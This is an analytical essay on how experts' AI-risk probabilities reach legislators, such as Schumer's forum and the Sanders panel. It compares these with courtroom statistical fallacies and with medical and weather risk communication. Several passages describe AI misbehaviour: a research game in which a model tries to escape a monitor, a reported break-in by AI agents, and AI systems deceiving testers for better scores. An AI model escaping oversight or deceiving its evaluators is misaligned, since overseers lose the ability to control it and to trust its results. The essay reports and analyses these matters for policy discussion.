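On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on the long-term risks of AI and "doomsday scenarios". Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported, citing people in the room, that he began by asking every participant for their p(doom). One participant called this "kind of surreal" and said that the answers varied widely or that people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed to Axios that the topic had come up but would not give his own number.

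The story is probably true, although only anonymous participants say that Schumer asked everyone the question. It does not appear in his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), in which he promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms". *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) lists four points of agreement but no probabilities.

The answers varied, which is unsurprising given who took part. According to the Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, the participants included the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm, and Bengio. Some of the variation may also have come from the question, if Schumer didn't specify what event he was asking about or by what date.

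Axios did not publish the individual answers, so the public learned something about the mood in the room but not anyone's estimate. Schumer told reporters that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected, and the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that the panelists had "brought a calmer approach".

### "A lot higher than 20%"

At the end of April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a public discussion at the Capitol with two researchers from North America and two from China. The full transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders asked whether people like Hinton were exaggerating when they gave "a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity". Hinton had given that figure as the chance of AI taking over.

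Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, answered first. He said that they were "sugarcoating it" and that the risk was likely "a lot higher than 20%" "if we steam ahead with completely unregulated AI". He was estimating the chance that humanity would "end civilization as we know it", which many people could survive, and he gave no date.

David Krueger of the University of Montreal put the risk above 50 percent "if we don't do anything". He also pointed out that Hinton's own view, before allowing for other experts' opinions, was closer to 50 percent. Krueger was less careful in saying that surveys showed most AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equally bad. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, a majority gave that answer to only one of the four questions, and by a single percentage point.

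Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, agreed that the danger was real but gave no number. Sanders asked the fourth panelist, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, a different question. Nobody on the panel argued for a low estimate. Tegmark had organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Krueger had initiated that year's joint statement on the risk of extinction.

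The two conditions are not purely hypothetical. Later in the discussion, Tegmark complained that the United States regulates AI less than sandwiches. He seems to have considered "completely unregulated" a fair description of current policy, so his estimate is roughly the risk he expects if Congress does nothing. Neither he nor Krueger said how high the risk would be if Congress acted.

#### The paper Tegmark cited

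Tegmark said that he based his professional opinion on a paper his group had recently published at NeurIPS, but he didn't name it. He probably meant *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. It studies how often a weaker AI system can successfully supervise a stronger one in four simplified games, and does not estimate the chance that civilization ends.

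In one game, a language model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, a second plays the monitor trying to stop it, and a third decides what happens. Engels and colleagues used the results to predict how often supervision would succeed if the supervised system were 400 points stronger than its supervisor on a rating scale borrowed from chess, where a player with that lead should score about 91 percent. They estimated 9.4 percent for the escape game and 51.7 percent for a debate game, in which a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

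These probabilities are conditional, because the stronger AI in the escape game is instructed to try to get out. Estimating the chance that civilization ends also requires estimating how likely it is that someone will build such a system, that it will try to escape, that real supervision will work as it does in the games, and that an escape will be that destructive. Engels and colleagues left it to future work to estimate the chance of losing control realistically. Tegmark may have good reasons for going above 20 percent, but he must have made most of these other estimates himself.

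Something similar may have happened a year earlier. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark had calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, and linked the figure to a paper he wrote with three students. If the 90 percent comes from the escape game, in which supervision failed 90.6 percent of the time, then a failure rate in a role-playing exercise was reported as the probability of an existential threat.

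#### How others retold the exchange

An AI-written summary, Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), kept the condition that development "proceeds without regulation" but replaced the end of civilization with "catastrophic AI outcomes". It also reported that the paper itself suggested a risk above 20 percent, and described the discussion as a committee hearing at which witnesses testified. Someone who read only this summary would think that a Senate committee had heard a research finding, when in fact one senator had invited a guest who gave his opinion. A second Citizen Portal summary, *Sen. Sanders panelizes experts who say runaway AI could threaten humanity*, correctly described the event as a panel that Sanders had convened.

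Much of the American criticism was aimed at cooperating with China on AI safety or letting other countries set the standards. Pekingnology quotes such objections from Fox News, a *Washington Post* editorial and the Treasury secretary. In the reactions it quotes, no one disputes the 20 percent figure.

### Warnings without a number in September 2026

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September and Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 percent, Sanders announced he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Greg Casar, who was working on the ban with him, called on Congress to hold hearings and pass it. Common Dreams included Hubinger's number in its report, but neither politician cited it in the statements quoted there. Sanders said only that the people building AI admit it "could threaten the future of humanity". This wording avoids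 misquoting anyone but doesn't indicate how large the risk is.

Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, published beforehand, the speakers were to be Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents that summer. The planned topics included a pause in AI development. Because the briefing was private, it is unclear whether Hinton gave the senators his 10 to 20 percent estimate, his own higher estimate or no number.

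### The risk with a law and without it

A senator deciding how to vote on a bill needs separate estimates of the risk if the bill passes and the risk if it doesn't. An overall estimate combines the two. Suppose three experts all think a bill has a 50 percent chance of passing and put the overall chance of catastrophe at 10 percent.

| Expert | Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Overall risk | Effect of the law |
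|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the law would work | 18% | 2% | 10% | 16 points lower |
| Thinks the law would do nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% | None |
| Thinks the law would move development to more reckless countries | 8% | 12% | 10% | 4 points higher |

If the senator asks for a p(doom), as Schumer did, all three experts will say 10 percent, even though one has a strong reason to vote for the bill and another has a reason to vote against it.

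A low overall estimate can mislead a senator into thinking the danger is too small to justify a law. If the bill's chance of passing rises to 90 percent, the overall estimate of the expert who thinks it would work falls to 3.6 percent (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 18). The estimate is low only because the expert expects the bill to pass, and the expert still puts the risk at 18 percent without it.

A commenter on AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the same point with the example of an asteroid. If everyone were sure that a mission to divert it would succeed, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission.

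The commenter doubts that anyone can make this comparison for AI, because companies already try to make their products reliable and controllable, so it is unclear what a world without safety efforts would look like. This is a problem for a phrase like "completely unregulated". It matters less for a vote on a particular bill, since the senator can compare the world with the bill to the world without it, including whatever companies would do voluntarily.

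Dropping the condition from an estimate is especially harmful in a legislature, where members may be voting on that condition. In September 2026 Christiano wrote, as quoted by Axios, that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment". A lawmaker could try to prevent that by forbidding companies to build superintelligence until alignment improves. If a colleague shortens the statement to "Christiano expects us to lose control", it sounds as though lawmakers can do nothing to prevent it.

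Two conditional estimates would still be guesses, and some critics think that guesses of this kind should have no place in lawmaking.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the essay on which the asteroid comment appeared. They object to governments acting on forecasts of AI catastrophe, though not to forecasting it as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that an expert's hunch does not provide one, particularly for a burdensome measure such as restricting the open release of AI models.

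They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to calculate a rate from a reference class, a set of similar cases, as an insurer does with past accidents among similar drivers. AI catastrophe has no good reference class. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

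A forecaster can also use a theory to estimate the risk of something that has never happened. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to one large enough to wipe out humanity. Russell gave the Senate Judiciary Committee a similar example from nuclear power. He recalled that the safety standard had risen from one major core accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million, and credited a real scientific understanding of reactor materials and designs. He said the equivalent understanding of AI was in its infancy.

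That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which AI as Normal Technology calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the AI experts answered 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter answered 12 percent or more. Participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

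#### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is little reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of very small risks, because ordinary scoring hardly detects when such risks are exaggerated. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the two disagree on only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

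Those enormous numbers depend on mixing rare events with common ones. If someone instead collected 1,000 unrelated questions about events that each had a true chance of one in a thousand, a forecaster who gave each event a 1 percent chance would expect about ten to happen, but only about one would. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable". But their broader point holds, because someone who is good at forecasting rare storms or bank failures may have no particular skill at forecasting AI catastrophe.

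#### What officials hear

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers communicate better than words. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would have used that term only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They say experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

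Khan's remark only partly supports them. If she hadn't given the 15 percent figure, listeners would have heard only that a senior regulator was an optimist about AI, and would probably have assumed that she thought a catastrophe very unlikely. Because she gave it, they could see that she and her critics meant different things by "optimist".

### The case for using them anyway

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and previously for the organisation that ran the 2022 tournament, wrote a reply to the essay. She argues that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts but hide them in words. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean.

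If nobody can estimate the risk from AI well enough to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone could know that restrictions would increase that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor could drop that claim and keep the rest of their argument, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom.

AI Impacts defends the use of uncertain estimates by arguing that every policy rests on a guess about the future. Even a government that leaves AI alone is guessing that the danger is small enough to accept. This is a good answer to anyone who treats inaction as neutral, but it doesn't show that a particular guess is good enough to justify a particular law.

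Hickman also argues that a forecast can be useful without a clear reference class. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave Russia a 34 percent chance of invading Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45 percent by late January and 70 percent on 11 February, while news outlets were still publishing contradictory predictions. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows how forecasters can sum up scattered evidence in a number they keep updating. But they could watch troop movements, and their question would be resolved within about a year. People forecasting an AI catastrophe by 2100 have neither advantage.

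Hickman's other main example contains a mistake. She imagines someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a certain huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1 percent. She suggests that if the attack happened, this person might raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. But a 1 percent chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already comes to one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's original estimate for every route to catastrophe combined. They could consistently raise their estimate to one in 10,000 at most. The mistake still helps her case, because nobody could have found it if she had written only that a sceptic would become "much more concerned".

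#### When the size of the number matters

How much this dispute matters to a senator depends on what a law would cost. If the tournament's 0.25 and 12 percent are two estimates of the risk without a law, a law that halved the risk would lower it by about 0.13 percentage points on the low estimate and 6 points on the high one.

If a law imposes little burden, such as a duty to report accidents, a senator might support it even if it reduces the risk by just 0.1 points, and can vote for it without deciding which estimate is better. This is close to the recommendation of Narayanan and Kapoor, who want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But another commenter on their essay suggests that the policies should also be good enough if the risk is high.

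A senator might want a ban on superintelligence to reduce the risk by at least one percentage point. The ban would meet that threshold under the high estimate but not under the low one, so the senator has to judge which estimate is closer to the truth. The tournament's forecasters argued about this for months without settling it.

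## Courtroom statistics and the prosecutor's fallacy

Juries, like senators, sometimes have to decide what follows from a probability an expert gives them. In a criminal trial, the number usually measures the rarity of a piece of evidence, such as a blood type. Lawyers, witnesses and journalists have often mistaken it for the chance that the defendant is innocent.

The general name for this error is the transposed conditional, which means mistaking the probability of A given B for the probability of B given A. Balding (1997), in *Probable cause*, compares it to reasoning that because a cow has four legs, anything with four legs is a cow. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, called the courtroom version the prosecutor's fallacy. One of them had met an experienced prosecutor who believed that if 10 percent of people share the culprit's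 blood type, a defendant who has it is 90 percent likely to be guilty.

### What a match proves

Suppose the culprit's blood, left at the scene, has a trait that 1 person in 10,000 has. The police find a man with the trait and have no other evidence against him. A million other people could have committed the crime.

If a million innocent people each have a 0.01 percent chance of sharing a trait with the culprit, about 100 of them will have it. A man who matches is therefore one of about 101 people, including the culprit, and the chance that he is innocent is about 99 percent. A prosecutor might wrongly conclude that this chance is only 0.01 percent, which is the chance that an innocent person matches.

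P(match given innocent) = 0.01%

P(innocent given match) ≈ 100 / 101 ≈ 99%

Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities. It is simplest when written in odds:

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds of guilt before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the person is guilty, divided by its probability if the person is innocent. The culprit is certain to match, so the ratio here is 1 ÷ 0.0001, or 10,000. Before the match, the odds that this man did it were 1 to 1,000,000. Afterwards they are 10,000 to 1,000,000, or 1 to 100.

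The odds of guilt before the match depend on the other evidence in the case. If that evidence had already made the man as likely to be guilty as innocent, the match would raise the odds of guilt to 10,000 to 1, and the chance of innocence would be about 0.01 percent. The prosecutor's shortcut gives the right answer when the odds start out even, which may be why it seems reasonable.

Thompson and Schumann also describe an opposite error, the defense attorney's fallacy, which treats the match as worthless because 100 other people share the trait. The match has narrowed a million possible suspects to about 100, and few of them are likely to have any other link to the crime.

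### Collins, Deen and Clark

In 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a white woman with a blond ponytail and a Black man with a beard and moustache, who drove off in a yellow car. Malcolm and Janet Collins roughly fitted the description. At their trial the prosecutor proposed a probability for each characteristic, including 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car and 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache. He multiplied these probabilities to get a 1 in 12 million chance that any given couple would have all the characteristics, and the jury convicted the Collinses.

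In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm's conviction. The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of his probabilities and had multiplied them as if the characteristics were independent, although men with beards usually have moustaches too. Even if 1 in 12 million were correct, it would be the chance that a random couple matched the description, not the chance that this couple was innocent. Using the prosecutor's figure, the court calculated a chance of over 40 percent that at least one other couple in the area matched.

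That calculation depends heavily on how many couples could have been at the scene, which the court admitted nobody could determine. The 40 percent figure requires about 12 million couples, and with 3 million the same formula gives about 12 percent.

DNA evidence produced much smaller probabilities, and these came from real data. At Andrew Deen's trial in England, prosecution witnesses confused the probability of the DNA evidence if he was innocent, 1 in 3 million, with the probability that he was innocent. The Court of Appeal overturned his conviction in *Regina v Deen* (1993), partly for this reason. If a million other men could have committed a crime, and there was no other evidence, a 1 in 3 million match would still leave a 25 percent chance that the defendant was innocent.

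The best-known British case is that of Sally Clark, whose first son died in December 1996 and her second in January 1998, both aged about two months. At her trial for murder, the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that a family like hers had about a 1 in 8,500 chance of losing a baby to sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), in which a baby dies from unexplained natural causes. He squared this to get about 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. In November 1999 the jury found her guilty by ten votes to two.

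In an October statement, the Royal Statistical Society (2001) criticised two errors. The first was squaring the figure, which is valid only if the deaths are independent. Unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely. Some newspapers made the second error by reporting 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental. The society pointed out that two murders are also very unlikely, so the jury had to compare the two explanations.

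Philip Dawid, a statistician who worked for Clark's defence, made that comparison in *Statistics and the Law* (2008). He used official figures and Meadow's method of multiplication to get a chance of about 1 in 2 billion that a mother would murder two babies. Compared with 1 in 73 million for two SIDS deaths, this gives odds of guilt of about 1 to 27, or a 3.5 percent chance. Dawid did not believe this number either, because he considered the murder figure at least as spurious as Meadow's and the comparison leaves out all the medical evidence. He wanted to show that the rarity of one explanation means nothing unless it is compared with the rarity of the other. Otherwise, he noted, one could prove that both boys were still alive, since their deaths were also very unlikely beforehand.

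Clark's first appeal failed. The judges declined to hear Dawid and another statistician in person, and one judge remarked that "it's hardly rocket science". Her second appeal succeeded in January 2003, mainly because of medical evidence that a pathologist had not disclosed. It is therefore unclear how much the 1 in 73 million figure contributed to her conviction, or how much discrediting it contributed to her release.

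### How people respond to the numbers

Thompson and Schumann tested whether the wording of a statistic encourages the fallacy. They gave 144 undergraduates a description of a robbery in which the suspect's hair matched a hair in the robber's ski mask. Half read that there was only a 2 percent chance of such a match if the suspect was innocent. The others read that 2 percent of people have matching hair, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

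| Wording | Concluded exactly 98% likely to be guilty | Gave the match no weight | Average probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of a match if innocent | 16 of 72 | 6 of 72 | 72% |
| 2% of people, or 20,000 in the city | 3 of 72 | 12 of 72 | 53% |

Both groups had the same information, but the first was about five times as likely to give the answer that the prosecutor's fallacy produces. (A few of these students may have reasoned correctly. Anyone who thought the suspect 50 percent likely to be guilty before the match should have ended up at 98 percent.)

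Most students made a different mistake and gave the match too little weight. Each had estimated the probability of guilt before learning about the hair. Updating those estimates by Bayes' rule would have given an average of 93 percent, but the students' actual average after learning of the match was 63 percent.

In a second experiment, 73 students read about a murder suspect whom a detective considered 10 percent likely to be guilty. The suspect then turned out to share the killer's blood type, which is found in 1 percent of people. The detective's estimate should have risen to 92 percent, but the students' average answer was 28 percent. The students also read an argument for each fallacy, and 50 of them accepted the defence's argument while 21 accepted the prosecution's. Two thirds thought at least once that the detective should not change his estimate.

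The participants were students who read short summaries for course credit, whereas real jurors hear a whole trial and deliberate together. Still, the experiments are evidence against the claim that a small probability always overwhelms people. People can overreact to a number or ignore it, depending on how a lawyer presents it.

### Reporting the strength of the evidence

A forensic scientist who compares two DNA samples can estimate how much more probable the result is if the samples came from the same person than if they came from different people. This is called the likelihood ratio. The scientist can't work out the probability that the defendant is guilty, because that also depends on alibis, witnesses and other evidence. Forensic scientists increasingly report their findings as likelihood ratios and leave the odds of guilt to the jury. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios*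 (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) lists supporters of this approach, including the Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association and the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales.

Some laboratories translate the ratio into words. On one European scale, a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000 becomes "strong support" for one hypothesis over the other. The boundaries are arbitrary, and different scales use different phrases for the same ratio.

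People can also transpose a likelihood ratio. Lawyers Weekly's *Statistical theatre* describes an Australian case, *R v Keir*, involving bones found under a house. An expert testified that the DNA from the bones was about 660,000 times more likely if they came from a child of two particular parents than if they came from a random couple's child. The jury heard this as odds of 660,000 to 1 that the bones belonged to the alleged victim. An appeal court identified this as the prosecutor's fallacy in 2002.

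#### Whether lay people understand it

Researchers measure how much weight people give to a likelihood ratio by asking for their odds before and after they hear it, then dividing the later odds by the earlier ones. Someone whose odds move from 1:100 to 1:10 has treated the evidence as having a ratio of ten, even if the expert gave a different figure.

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that people nearly always gave the evidence far too little weight. When an expert reported a ratio of 1 million, the median person often treated it as less than ten. Stating the same strength of evidence in words or as the chance of a random match did not reliably help. In some studies, people who heard that the evidence gave weak support for guilt took it as evidence of innocence.

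Some of this caution may be sensible. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match for one innocent person in 1,000, a reported match can't multiply the odds of guilt by more than about 1,000, however rare the DNA profile is. But a realistic allowance for laboratory errors would not usually reduce that multiplier from a million to ten.

Explaining the ratio has not helped much either. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed people a video of an expert's testimony, with or without an explanation of what a likelihood ratio means. Those who heard the explanation were no less likely to give answers consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy. Morrison and colleagues report that, among people whose answers could distinguish correct reasoning from the fallacy, 7 of the 232 who heard the explanation updated their odds correctly,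 compared with 2 of the 272 who did not hear it.

An English court went further in the 1990s, when it let jurors calculate the odds that Denis Adams was guilty. The DNA evidence against him seemed overwhelming, but the victim said he did not look like her attacker, and he had an alibi. At his retrial the defence explained Bayes' rule to the jurors and gave them calculators and a form for entering their own probabilities. The prosecution put the likelihood ratio for the DNA at 200 million. Balding reports that the defence suggested 2 million, which gave odds of guilt as low as 3 to 1 after allowing for the other evidence. With the prosecution's ratio, those odds become 300 to 1. The jury convicted Adams again. The Court of Appeal, which had overturned his first conviction, had already said that jurors should rely on their "individual common sense and knowledge of the world" and not on a formula.

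The format may matter less when people have more to read. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, cites an experiment by Bali and Martire in which participants read an entire expert report instead of a short extract. Their assessments didn't differ significantly whether the report gave a likelihood ratio, a random-match probability, a phrase or an unqualified conclusion. This suggests that a likelihood ratio does no harm in a full report, but it doesn't show that readers understood the ratio.

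The argument for the likelihood ratio is therefore that it is the right quantity for a forensic scientist to report, but there is little evidence that it prevents the prosecutor's fallacy. Counts of people, like the 20,000 in Thompson and Schumann's experiment, have worked better against that fallacy, although they may encourage the defence fallacy.

### How far the diagnosis fits AI estimates

Most mistakes in reporting AI estimates are not transposed conditionals. Headlines that gave Paul Christiano's "50-50 chance of doom" without mentioning human-level AI reported P(doom given human-level AI) as P(doom). Transposing the conditional would have meant reporting a 50 percent chance that human-level AI exists if doom occurs.

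Dropping a condition usually distorts an estimate less than transposing a conditional does. If the condition has an even chance of being met, dropping it at most doubles the estimate. In the blood example, transposing the conditional changed a 99 percent chance of innocence into 0.01 percent, a factor of almost 10,000. A dropped condition is also easier to fix, since an editor only has to put a phrase back. Correcting a transposed conditional requires another number, such as how many other people could have committed the crime.

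#### Ord's one in ten and one in six

Transposition becomes a real danger when someone publishes estimates for several risks together. In a 2020 book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the chance of one from AI at 1 in 10. His definition of existential catastrophe, like Carlsmith's, includes some futures in which people survive.

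Dividing one figure by the other gives AI's share of the total:

P(caused by AI given a catastrophe) = (1/10) ÷ (1/6) = 60%

On Ord's figures, if a catastrophe happens, there is a 60 percent chance that AI causes it. A careless writer could misreport this as a 60 percent chance of catastrophe if someone builds advanced AI. That probability can't be calculated from Ord's two figures alone, because it also depends on how likely such AI is. If advanced AI had a 50 percent chance of arriving within the century and accounted for all of the AI risk, the chance of catastrophe once it arrived would be 20 percent. A writer could also drop the condition and report a 60 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, six times Ord's estimate.

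The 60 percent share doesn't measure how large the danger is. If the total risk were 1 in 600 and the risk from AI were 1 in 1,000, AI's share would still be 60 percent. If every other danger disappeared, AI's share would rise to 100 percent while the risk from AI stayed the same. The share is useful to someone dividing a fixed budget among the risks, but they would also need to know how much the money could reduce each one.

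#### Who warns

People can also transpose a claim about the experts themselves, and wrongly conclude that most experts warn about AI because most of the people who warn about AI are experts. Suppose 400 people sign an open letter and 300 of them are AI researchers. Three quarters of the signatories are experts, but if there are 20,000 AI researchers, about as many as AI Impacts contacted in 2023, only 1.5 percent of them signed.

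The other 98.5 percent may agree with the letter, disagree or never have seen it. Finding out what most experts think requires surveying them, which brings the problems of wording and response rates that AI Impacts ran into. David Krueger did cite surveys to Senator Sanders, though he overstated their results.

There is no known clear published example of either mistake, whether with Ord's figures or with lists of signatories. Both are easy to make, but there is no evidence that they have caused much of the confusion about AI estimates.

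#### Evidence from AI systems

Bayes' rule also helps us judge what a new incident shows. Suppose an AI system bent on taking over would have a 90 percent chance of deceiving its testers. A system caught deceiving its testers isn't necessarily 90 percent likely to be bent on taking over, because harmless systems might also deceive testers, for example to get a better score.

If 90 percent of dangerous AI systems and 30 percent of harmless ones would deceive their testers, the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 30, or 3. Someone who previously gave a system a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to 3 to 9 after discovering such deception. That is a 25 percent chance, a serious increase but still far below 90 percent. If nearly every harmless system would also deceive its testers, the discovery should hardly change the estimate.

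An AI researcher could therefore follow forensic practice and report how strongly a result supports one hypothesis over another, without giving a p(doom). But the researcher would have to guess at least one of the two probabilities in the ratio, because there is no database of AI takeovers like the DNA databases that laboratories use to estimate the chance of a random match. A p(doom) like Hubinger's involves even more guesswork, because it combines the starting odds with all the evidence. A forensic scientist would be doing the same by telling the jury how likely the defendant is to be guilty.

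Two other errors from these trials more closely resemble the problems with AI estimates. Meadow multiplied two probabilities as if the deaths were independent, and a forecaster who treats the steps towards an AI catastrophe as independent can underestimate its probability in the same way. The prosecutor in *Collins* multiplied guesses, then invited the jurors to replace them with their own. The court took this as a sign that he had no evidence for his numbers. Carlsmith also invited readers to replace his probabilities, but he presented them as his own unstable judgments, whereas the prosecutor told the jury he had given them mathematical proof.

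## Cancer tests, rain forecasts and extinction odds

Students in Thompson and Schumann's study fell for the prosecutor's fallacy less often when they read a statistic as "20,000 people" instead of "2 percent". Psychologists have studied the same change of wording in medicine, where doctors have records of thousands of earlier patients. Nobody has records of earlier AI catastrophes, so it is less clear that counts would help there.

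### Eight of 103 women

A 1995 study by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage used problems like this one. One percent of women who attend a breast cancer screening have the disease. The test detects 80 percent of those cancers but also gives a false alarm to 9.6 percent of the women without cancer. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

The answer is 7.8 percent, lower than most people expect. The physician David Eddy reported in 1982 that about 95 of 100 doctors in an informal test had put the chance at around 75 percent. They had apparently transposed the conditional, like the witnesses at Andrew Deen's trial.

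With percentages, the correct calculation is

P(cancer given positive test) = (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The calculation hardly needs a formula when it uses counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the about 103 women who test positive have cancer.

Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They include the base rate, which here is 10 women with cancer in every 1,000. Some counts leave it out. If a doctor says that 80 of 100 women with cancer test positive, and 96 of 1,000 women without it, the patient still has to find out what share of women have cancer.

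Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 such problems. The students reasoned correctly 16 percent of the time with percentages and 46 percent of the time with natural frequencies. In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined 35 articles from two decades of research and found a smaller gain, from about 4 percent correct with percentages to about 24 percent with natural frequencies. Diagrams helped with both formats. So did a shorter version of the problem that gives only the two numbers needed, the 103 women who test positive and the 8 of them who have cancer.

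#### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attribute the effect to evolution. For most of human history, people learned about risks by seeing cases one at a time and remembering how many turned out badly. Percentages are only a few centuries old, so on this view the mind handles counts more easily.

Other psychologists think counts help because they show clearly which group is part of which. The 8 women are among the 103, who are among the 1,000. In 2001 Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez tested this idea by describing a single person's chances, such as 8 chances in 1,000 of being ill and testing positive. People did roughly as well with these chances as with counts of patients. Gigerenzer's side replied that such chances are natural frequencies, worded differently.

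The dispute matters for AI estimates because an AI catastrophe has never happened. If people need real counts of past events, natural frequencies can't help them much here. But if they only need to see which group contains which, an imaginary set of futures might work too.

### Thirty percent of what?

In 2005 Gigerenzer and four colleagues published a survey of pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York. The researchers asked what a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow means and offered three answers: it will rain tomorrow for 30 percent of the time, it will rain tomorrow in 30 percent of the area, or it will rain on 30 percent of days like tomorrow.

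When meteorologists forecast a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three out of ten cases when conditions are like today's. New York was the only city where a majority chose this answer. It was the least popular answer in all four European cities, where most people preferred "30 percent of the time". Some people thought the forecast meant something else, such as that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

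New Yorkers may have done better because they had been hearing such forecasts since the 1960s, though one city is weak evidence. Someone who misunderstands a rain forecast will usually still take an umbrella when the number is high. Misunderstanding a number is more serious when people are arguing about what it means for policy.

A forecast about AI can be misread in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now also runs a regular survey of experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. It asked the experts what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world looked most like a "rapid" progress scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The average expert answered 23 percent, and the institute's post *Introducing LEAP* originally reported this as a 23 percent chance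 of rapid progress by 2030.

That 23 percent is a share of people, so it can't be read as a probability. Someone could be certain that progress will fall short of the rapid scenario and still expect 23 of every 100 panelists to disagree. A commenter on the post compared this to an election forecast, where a candidate expected to get 55 percent of the vote might have a 70 or 90 percent chance of winning. The institute corrected both the post and the report.

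The standard measure of an AI catastrophe can lead to another version of the mistake. The institute defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. A 10 percent chance of such a catastrophe therefore involves two different 10 percent figures, and a hurried reader could easily overlook one.

Rewriting a rain forecast as a frequency doesn't reliably make it easier to understand. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes a 2009 study by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency. It also reviews experiments from 2008 in which the format mattered much less than whether the forecast suited the decision people had to make.

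These results are consistent with the research on cancer tests. In the screening problem, people have to combine three numbers, and using natural frequencies leaves less to calculate. A rain forecast has only one number, so there is nothing to combine. The reader lacks the reference class, which a forecaster can supply in either format by adding "of days like tomorrow".

### A hundred possible futures

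Tomorrow will also happen only once, but its chance of rain has a reference class because there have been many similar days. Anyone can check whether it rained on about 30 percent of the days when forecasters gave a 30 percent chance. According to *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, people make better decisions about the weather and trust forecasts more when the probabilities pass this check.

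Risk analysts often define risk in the same way. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, describes it as how often a bad outcome occurs in a well-defined set of outcomes, and gives the example of a 1 in 8 million yearly risk of dying in a flood in the United States. The paper contrasts this with the risk of unique events.

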